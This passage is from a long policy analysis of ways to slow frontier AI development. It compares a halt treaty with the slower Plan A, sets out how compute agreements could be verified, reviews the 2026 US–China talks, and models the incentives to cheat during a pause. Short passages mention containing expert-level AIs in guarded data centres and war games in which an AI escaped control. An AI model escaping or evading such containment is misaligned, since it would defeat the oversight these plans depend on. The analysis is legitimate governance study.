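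The politics have become more favourable to regulation. Johnson reports that voters' hostility to AI and data centres shaped the midterm elections. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a new majority. But President Trump told reporters that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and a bill needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. His term runs until January 2029, so if he refused to sign any law that slowed development and Congress couldn't override him, the earliest such a law could be enacted would be early 2029. The illustrative forecast used earlier to compare lead times gives a 35 per cent chance that AGI arrives before then.

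Trump might accept part of Amodei's plan. The White House accord already favours embedded evaluators, and mandatory testing would extend what the government does now. But these parts of the plan would slow AI least. The speed limit and the thresholds would probably meet more resistance, unless another incident changed opinion as quickly as the Hugging Face attack changed Amodei's.

### Lifland's case for pausing now

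Lifland supports embedded evaluators, mandatory testing and government power to block models, and finds the waiting period promising. Lifland and Amodei mainly disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and in November that the right choices could make it "very small". Lifland doesn't believe anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. If Lifland is right, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China.

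Amodei's figures support part of this objection. He says American companies rarely lead China by more than 6 to 12 months, but he wants to gain one to two years. Even if the companies used up their whole lead, they would gain at most half of the two years, unless export controls held China back further. Lifland complains that Amodei still mentions international coordination only sparingly.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the US government tried to slow China down.

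Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. But the first reason is weaker against Lifland's plan than against an unconditional halt. A three-month pause would use up a quarter to a half of the United States' lead, and the country could resume work if China wouldn't negotiate. However, diplomats might need far longer than three months, and the government would have to decide when to give up on talks while its lead was disappearing.

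The stronger objection is that an immediate pause is infeasible. OpenAI has twice stopped training within a few months, so the companies can pause at short notice. But an immediate pause by all of them needs either an agreement that competition law may forbid or an order from a president who has ruled out slowing AI development. A new law would probably come too late for an immediate pause. Lifland's plan therefore depends on changing Trump's mind, or on companies stopping first and asking for legal protection afterwards.

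## International agreements to limit AI

A national law binds only the companies within its reach, and governments often refuse to slow their own companies because they fear foreign rivals will carry on. An international agreement could restrain domestic and foreign companies at once. Two groups have published designs detailed enough to compare. One would halt AI development, possibly for decades, and the other would let it continue slowly until 2040 while the United States and China inspected each other's data centres.

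### A halt until AI is safe to build

Scher and colleagues at MIRI published their draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a hundredth of what the largest runs use today. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would examine the code and data and allow only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train one further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

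Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared site. Even under the designers' generous assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to complete 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to complete 10<sup>24</sup>, so owners of clusters this small could do little harm. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and the treaty's governing council could cap yearly chip production.

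The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better methods would make the cap less effective. The ban includes research on training AI across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips. Funding, teaching or publishing the most dangerous research would be illegal too. Scientists could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as finding drugs or modelling the climate.

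At first only the United States and China would sit on the council, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. Scher and colleagues want every other country to join. Countries that refused could not buy AI chips from members, and members could impose sanctions on them. If those countries tried to build superintelligence, members could also disrupt their projects.

Scher and colleagues admit that nobody has the political will for this yet. They propose starting with measures that build confidence and openness between countries, and adding restrictions as support grows. Countries could also collect their chips in stages. For example, they could declare sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, but this would give a government more time to hide the rest.

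The treaty has no end date. Countries might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had reliably solved alignment problems for years, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and a single, globally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. Scher and colleagues think meeting these conditions could take decades.

The draft treaty lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, it wasn't obvious that using them could bring superintelligence much closer. That reasoning is weaker now that companies rely on their models for a growing share of AI research. A government that adopted the treaty today would also have to monitor what people do with existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than detecting a new training run.

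### A deal that slows AI without stopping it

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents the other design, Plan A, as a story about the next 14 years. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, wants development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The story runs as follows:

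1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to declare their chips, put them in data centres that the other side can inspect, and forbid runaway self-improvement.
2. In the early 2030s companies keep training better models, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together.
3. Around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost everything, the ceiling nearly stops rising.
4. Vast numbers of these expert-level AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them.
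5. In 2040 development restarts and leads to superintelligence.

The last date is flexible. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, told 80,000 Hours that the pause should last longer if alignment was going badly. Even with AI development slowed, the economy in the story roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs in 2036–37.

Plan A begins with two countries and expands over a year or two to include most others with large AI programmes or a role in the chip supply chain. Each government regulates its own companies, which must publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, but keep customers' conversations and model weights private. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this rule because "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

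The number of chips keeps growing under Plan A, which creates an overhang. To stop either side from exploiting it if the deal broke down, each would be able to destroy the other's newer chips. For example, a chip might stop working unless it regularly received a code from the rival country. The two countries could also build their new data centres abroad, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where each side could seize the other's without attacking its rival's homeland.

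### Why the designs differ

| | 2025 draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Members | United States and China lead; aims for every country | United States and China, then most countries with AI programmes or chip industries |
| Training | Banned above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Allowed under a shared, rising ceiling on capability |
| Chips | Monitored; production may be capped | Monitored; numbers keep growing, but rivals can destroy new ones |
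| Research on better general methods | Banned or controlled | Slowed and published |
| Length | Until AI is safe to build, possibly decades | About 11 years, or longer if alignment isn't solved |

Both designs control chips and training, so they cover non-agentic AI as well as agents. They differ because their designers disagree about how long a deal can last and whether expert-level AIs could safely help with alignment.

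Scher and colleagues doubt that such AIs would be both trustworthy and able to solve the problem quickly, and call relying on them an irresponsible gamble. The AI Futures Project expects any deal to break down eventually, so it wants people to use the time a deal provides. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He also worries that better methods will undermine any limit on chips within a few decades.

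If a deal is likely to last about ten years, Plan A uses that time better than a halt, because people would still face building dangerous AI after the halt collapsed, and they would have less experience with it. If a deal could last forty years, a halt looks safer. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if countries adopt Plan A, and says he might support a shutdown instead if it proved more feasible and more stable.

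### Declaring the chips

Countries that agreed to limit AI would not trust each other to keep the agreement, so each would need ways to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that countries could probably verify an agreement even if they had to do so very soon. But most of the technical methods it examines need years of development, and until they are ready, inspectors would have to visit in person.

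Each country would first list its chips and where they are. The other side can compare the list with factory and sales records, send people to count the chips, and install cameras to make sure none leave. All of this is possible now. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because developers can divide a training run among many sites.

Large sites are easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect trouble finding those with fewer than 100. Plan A estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

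The remaining 1.5 per cent could still be a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. If inspectors missed 1.5 per cent of those, 30,000 would stay hidden. Running together at 40 per cent of full speed, they could complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three months, roughly as many as today's largest training runs use.

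A secret project would also have to hide its electricity supply and staff, and it would need many experiments as well as one large training run. In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reply from Plan A's side estimates that such a project would have at most a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The reply gives the project about a 10 per cent chance of building an AI that beats top experts, undetected, before 2040.

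Smuggling makes it harder for a government to declare all its chips. Kokotajlo points out that the Chinese government may not know where all the chips smuggled into China are. If it doesn't, it couldn't prove that it had declared everything even if it wanted to, and American negotiators might suspect that the missing chips were being used in a secret project. He favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

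Engineers still have to build chips that can prove their location. Such a chip would answer signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so the chips would need much better protection against tampering.

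### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could also work permanently at the declared sites. The United States already stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras.

Inspectors at an AI data centre could check the cables as well as count the chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to everything else. The groups could still run existing models but would be very inefficient at training a large one together. This needs only small changes to existing equipment. Like other limits on connections, it would become less effective as methods of distributed training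 improved, which is one reason the draft treaty bans research on them.

A sealed processor beside each AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory, control which other chips it connects to, and destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

Military and intelligence sites are harder to check. The draft treaty would allow less intrusive inspections there to protect secrets, but these are the sites a suspicious rival would most want to see.

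### Checking what the chips computed

Each data centre could log its work, and inspectors would check whether the unexplained computing time was enough for a forbidden training run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours every 30 days. If inspectors can account for 98 per cent of them, the remaining 144,000 are enough for about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations at 40 per cent of full speed. An owner who hid that much every month would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in five months. To rule out a forbidden run over a whole year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the site's chip-hours.

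Inspectors can test the log by repeating some of the jobs and comparing the results. A small random sample is enough to catch a large fraud. If an owner disguised a forbidden run as 500 ordinary jobs and inspectors repeated 1 per cent of all jobs, they would have a 99 per cent chance of choosing at least one of the false jobs.

Finding somewhere to repeat the computing jobs is difficult because they may contain trade or military secrets. Both countries would have to trust that the computers used for checking leak nothing and give accurate results, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

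Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a device on every data cable between a cluster of chips and the outside world. The device computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An inspector can later ask for the original data, check them against the hash and have a secure facility repeat the computation. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that such devices would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. The cables inside a data centre carry far more traffic, and monitoring of those cables would probably have to be phased in.

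The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes combining these devices with repeated calculations on several different machines, so that one compromised machine can't hide a violation. Countries would still need to build the system and let each other try to break it. Alexander expects the technology for Plan A to take one to two years. 80,000 Hours estimates that the first equipment would cost under $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent more.

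### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Spies, satellites and defectors can find what a country leaves off its list. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, because these methods have strong precedents and can check many kinds of claim, including claims about research that needs few chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, also lists whistleblower protection as a verification method and warns that developers' own reports cannot replace outside checks.

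The number of people to interview is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview these people regularly and notice if several vanished from their jobs.

Governments could start the interviews at once, but they would have to create the protections. An employee in Shanghai who reported a secret state project would be taking a serious risk, so Scher and colleagues suggest offering asylum and money. Plan A relies less on employees taking such risks, because companies would publish their research logs continuously, where rivals motivated to find fault could read them. Kokotajlo thinks these rivals would notice a dangerous experiment much sooner than a few officials who visited once a month.

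### Objections to Plan A

Tom Davidson objects that the chips accumulated under Plan A would be "dry tinder" if the rules collapsed. Kokotajlo agrees that this is a danger, and gives the example of a step to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 but might take a month with the chips available in 2033. His proposed safeguard is the power to destroy those chips.

Davidson doubts that any country would carry out a threat to destroy a rival's chips. A country under nuclear attack would probably strike back, but one that caught its rival cheating on AI might do nothing if acting meant losing its own chips and wrecking its economy. Kokotajlo replies that carrying out the threat should badly hurt the country that makes it, because otherwise countries would make it over every trade dispute. He accepts that a government fairly sure of its safety methods might cheat anyway, betting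 that the others wouldn't act.

Davidson would instead restrict the building of data centres and let methods improve. If the deal then failed, countries would still need years to build the chips. Kokotajlo finds this very reasonable but prefers his own version, because nobody can uninvent a method and new methods are more likely than extra chips to break existing safety techniques. Extra chips would also let developers use a safer design that needed ten times as much computing power. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that limiting chips would be easier to enforce. That is a strong point in favour of Davidson's version.

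Other critics object to the openness. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that free publication has driven most progress in AI, and that somebody might publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. This reader wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. Kokotajlo answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to a stricter version if governments wanted one. Another participant suggested that if only the American and Chinese governments knew such a method, each could run superintelligent AIs without the other finding out. The first reader replied mainly that secrecy would at least delay the discovery.

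Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that governments would not need to monitor phones and home computers, which some people fear the plan would lead them to do. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, even with AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, far too many to recruit in secret.

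A more basic criticism is that people could not control millions of expert-level AIs, no matter what the inspectors saw. Alexander answers that the guards would watch everything the AIs do, and that the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. This might work for AIs no cleverer than their guards, but it depends on regulators recognising when a model has become too capable to contain. Kokotajlo worries most that they will approve something dangerous.

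China might also refuse a deal. Mowshowitz reports the view that China would accept equality with the United States but not permanent second place, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. Plan A proposes a compromise in which the United States would share its methods but keep more computing power. Kokotajlo says negotiators could change those terms. He expects China to want a deal only if its leaders fear losing control of AI or conclude that they can't catch up. He thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want one.

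Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before publication, thinks it puts too much emphasis on the race with China. Kokotajlo now partly agrees and wants the United States to regulate its own companies first. For example, a rule might require them to use at least 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers. Roughly half may now go to research and training. He guesses this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He thinks it wouldn't help China much, because Chinese companies copy many of their ideas from American ones.

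### How an agreement would end

Countries are more likely to sign a treaty if they know how it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight earlier treaties and families of treaties on weapons and the environment. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave, and none defines a goal that would end the treaty once met.

Finke assumes a cap on training compute that rises when some condition is met, and grades possible conditions on whether they reflect the real danger, are easy to verify, leave countries some freedom, and have worked before.

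| Condition for raising the cap | Reflects the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves countries free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time passes | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety and preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The condition for lifting a cap on AI that best reflects the danger is hard to define. A council of experts could decide when AI had become safe enough, but governments might resent its power or disagree about which risks matter. With a precise test, companies would have an incentive to satisfy the wording without making anything safer. If the rule required years without incidents, anyone who wanted to keep the cap would have an incentive to cause one.

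Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

Under this plan, one unhappy country can easily end the restrictions by rejecting every proposed condition, refusing the extension and waiting for them to expire. Under the draft treaty, by contrast, the council can loosen the limits only if all its members agree, so a disagreement leaves the limits in place. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of countries decide if unanimity looks unlikely, which would make it harder for one country to end the restrictions.

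The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to respond. But a member that gave notice of withdrawal would already have its data centres, so the others would have only four months' warning before it could start training. The power to destroy chips under Plan A is meant for that situation.

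### What past treaties suggest

Governments have limited technology before, sometimes to less than they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union each retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. These precedents are encouraging for a cap on chips and data centres, which are also large, expensive and countable. But neither set of limits was permanent; Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and the last successor to START expired in 2026.

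The record is worse for research that people can do in small laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while belonging to it. A ban on AI research would also be hard to verify. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because governments could not reliably detect them. An AI treaty could likewise leave out small experiments, but those might produce methods that make its other limits useless.

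The agreements to protect the ozone layer are the most encouraging precedent. Countries first agreed to study the problem, later limited the chemicals responsible, and eventually almost all of them joined. But industry had substitutes for those chemicals, and nobody expected the chemicals to determine which country would dominate the next century.

Kokotajlo thinks AI should be easier to restrain than nuclear weapons in one respect. A country's own missiles are very unlikely to attack it, but its AI might turn on it or help one person become a dictator. This gives leaders a reason to hold back even if they expect to win the race, but only if they believe the danger is real.

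Treaties can also take too long. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START on and off for nine years. If negotiations for an AI treaty began now and took as long, they would finish at the end of 2035. The illustrative forecast used earlier to compare lead times gives about a 72 per cent chance that AGI would come before then.

Governments can move faster in an emergency. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies within months of Germany's invasion in 1941. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games on advanced AI, and in a fair number of them the players for the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, after an AI had escaped control.

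### The talks of 2026

The United States and China have taken a first step. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

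The incident channel is the most useful result, because it resembles the confidence-building measures that the draft treaty would start with. But nothing the two governments have announced limits training, chips or research. A company could claim to keep AI "under human control" while building systems as fast as it liked.

Wider diplomacy has produced even less that would slow AI development. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

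Two weeks later, the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Even if countries met that deadline in late 2027, they would still need to negotiate limits and build ways to verify compliance.

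Plan A puts the chance of something like its proposal happening at 5 to 20 per cent. If the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent without the plan and 15 per cent with it, that chance lowers the expected risk by about 2 to 7 percentage points. Few of the other strategies could lower it by as much, so working towards the plan is not a waste of effort, even though it is unlikely to happen.

Timing is a bigger problem, because Plan A's deal comes in 2029, after the next American presidential election. Members of the same group now think AI could well beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Plan A would hold AI at that level from 2035. If they are right, the deal could easily come after the capability it is supposed to delay. An earlier deal would have to begin with inspectors, cameras and factory records, because the sealed processors and most of the other new equipment would not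 be ready.

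## How long restraint lasts against a rival

Until the United States and China reach a deal, either government risks giving the lead to the other country's AI companies if it slows its own. Amodei rejects a pause partly because of this race objection, and Anthropic argues in a statement about 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for China to catch up.

The objection is stronger the less time a rival needs to catch up. A country can hardly slow down alone if its rival needs only weeks, but it has time for a useful pause if the rival needs a year.

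The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Chinese developers copy American methods and train on the output of American models, so a halt would leave them with less and less to copy. The United States could also speed up again if China drew close. American companies can't yet stop a foreign government from stealing their models, so racing ahead might give China superhuman AI soon after the United States had it.

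The AI Futures Project adds that China might choose to slow down too. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments have both expressed concern about the risks. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which China tries to catch up on chips while using its strength in applying technology, for instance in factories. A country with that strategy would gain less from a short American pause than one trying to reach superintelligence first, but its leaders might change their plans if they saw a chance to lead.

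### How a follower catches up

Gan extends the hazard model described earlier to a leading country and a follower. The follower advances at a speed of

a + δ × G

Here a is the follower's own research, G is the capability gap between the two countries, and δ is the share of that gap that closes each month as ideas spread from the leader. Gan sets δ at about 10.6 per cent. The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips and better models.

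A simpler version, in which own research stays constant, shows how a six-month lead can last for 12 months. Suppose we measure capability in months of progress at the leader's usual pace, so that the gap is 6 and the follower, which has been keeping up, moves at a speed of 1. About 0.2 of that speed is its own research and 0.8 comes from the leader, which makes δ about 0.13. When the leader stops, the follower keeps going, but there is less to copy as the gap narrows. After six months it has covered about 4.1 of the 6 months' worth of progress and has slowed to less than half its original speed. The remaining 1.9 take another six months. The general formula is

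catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so the model isn't evidence for either figure. In the model, the two figures are consistent only if about four fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader. The share would have to be 94 per cent with a four-month lead and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead.

### How far behind China is

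Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from 4 to 14. In May 2026 CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese models that anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

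In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that this upset the common belief that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

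Government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 real software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so about 20 times. Kimi K3 was therefore close to the frontier in some skills and well behind in others. By late November the gap seemed likely to widen again. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) writes that it could reach nine months and blames export controls and a crackdown on distillation from American models.

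Six months is therefore a reasonable middle estimate. But all these comparisons were made while American companies were moving at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that planners should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. The answer depends on how much of China's capability comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and how much comes from American models, smuggled chips and espionage. Nobody seems to have measured that split, and Gan's figure of four fifths is only the value required to fit the model's other assumptions.

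### Rules that can make the world less safe

A leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's model this takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. But its lead would then shrink almost to nothing, leaving it no time to react to a surprise.

Gan also tests several pacing rules for the leader while the follower keeps racing. The figures cover the whole takeoff period, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

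| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe | Part caused by the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13 points |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves the compute to safety research | 29% | 10 points |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves the compute to customers | 71% | 18 points |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and spends 25% on safety | 41% | 31 points |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 36 points |
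| Keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 47 points |

The last two rules lower the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 per cent to 68 and 65, but they slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff period, when its AI is most capable and most dangerous. This gives the follower time to draw level, so the world has two highly dangerous AI programmes for longer. A pause at the start, or a low level of research throughout, puts more of the delay in the period when AI is weaker.

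Amodei's proposed waiting period is the same kind of rule as the limit to older models, though a short wait should have a smaller effect. Such a rule slows progress most at high levels of capability, which the AI Futures Project considers an advantage because safety research is more productive then. Gan's result is a strong reason to check what a rival would do in the meantime.

The result depends on Gan's assumption that the danger from both countries ends when either completes the takeoff period, perhaps because the winner's AI can defend the world against the other's. This assumption counts against delay. If the follower instead carries on to the end, the chance of catastrophe is about 99 per cent under a full-speed race or the risk ceiling, and 97 per cent if the leader uses only older models for research. Even a 12-month pause by the leader leaves it at 94 per cent. If the follower also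 adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the same pause lowers it to 47 per cent, which is a good argument for publishing safety research.

The leader can also gain time by making itself harder to copy. Halving the rate at which ideas spread would lengthen catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and would cut the risk left after the longest possible pause from 29 per cent to 18. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as tighter chip controls might, would lengthen catch-up time only to 13.3 months. Gan doesn't estimate what either measure would cost. tilmanr and Schaeffer would start by tackling distillation, because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and seems relatively easy to fix.

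### An agreement that runs out of time

If both countries pause, neither loses ground. In Gan's model, a 12-month joint pause leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29 per cent for a pause by the leader alone. But a joint pause can last longer. A 24-month pause lowers the chance to 7 per cent and a 36-month pause to 2.3 per cent, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger from both.

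Each country would still be tempted to cheat. Gan gives the outcomes the following invented values for one country.

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In this example, survival is worth 1 to each country and control of the future is worth 4, which the two countries share equally unless only one of them advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause and 40 per cent if both advance. Pausing reduces a country's payoff by 0.2 and advancing reduces it by 0.8, so a joint pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so both advance and each ends up with 1.0.

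If inspectors detect cheating before the cheater catches up, the other country restarts and the two race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection in time reaches 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. A fairly low chance of detection is therefore enough to deter cheating, but it offers little protection if a government cheats anyway, because the cheating would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

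Compute keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's example it doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating in month 24 has 16 times as much as it had at the beginning, even though the visible gap hasn't changed. The follower then catches up sooner, and inspectors have to work harder to detect the cheating in time. Each country will pay for monitoring only while the agreement is worth more, after that expense, than the payoff of 1.0 it would get from a race.

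| Month of the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. If restarting takes the leader two months, this happens at month 10.9 instead. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement can start.

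An agreement can also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research. This makes complying safer but doesn't make cheating safer, so both countries have more to lose and will pay more for inspections. In Gan's example, the requirement extends cooperation to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheater could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

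Plan A's pause lasts for five years. In Gan's main example, cooperation would fail in less than 20 months, and matched safety research would extend it to only a little over two years. If we apply the same equations to a longer pause, monitoring at half the cost would keep cooperation going for just over three years, and adding matched safety research would extend that to about three and a half.

The comparison is rough, because Gan freezes AI near the start of the takeoff period and Plan A freezes it near the end. Plan A would also let each country destroy the other's newer chips, which could slow a cheater directly. But the model shows a weakness in any long pause that lets chips accumulate. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the follower's compute stopped growing, its catch-up time wouldn't shrink. This supports Davidson's version of the plan,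 which restricts new data centres.

### Rivals with similar computing power

The follower in the main example does very little research of its own. Gan calculates that the leader could do as much with 1.7 per cent of its own compute. A follower with more compute would depend less on the leader's ideas, and so would slow down less when the leader stopped. In the table, the lag stays at six months while the amount of research the follower can do itself varies.

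| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Follower's progress that comes from the leader | Catch-up time at the start | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2% | 81% | 12 months | 18.9 |
| About 7% | 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| About 18% | 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 50% | None | 6 months | Can't start |
| 100% | None | 4.4 months | Can't start |

With equal compute, deterrence needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement could still start if monitoring cost half as much.

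The first row may be too optimistic about China. By the estimates given earlier, China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, when the largest designers had shipped some 20 million AI chips of varying power. Chinese companies might use their compute less effectively, or use less of it for research. But if their own work is equivalent to even 7 per cent of the leader's compute, cooperation ends after eight months in this model, less than half as long as in the main example.

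If the two countries are equal in capability as well, a cheater is ahead from the first day. How long the agreement lasts then depends on how big a lead the cheater needs to win. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if the cheater needs a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress, but it can't start if six months' worth is enough.

### Assumptions behind the dates

The general point, that a growing stock of chips gives a country less time to respond to cheating, is more reliable than any particular month. The dates depend on these assumptions:

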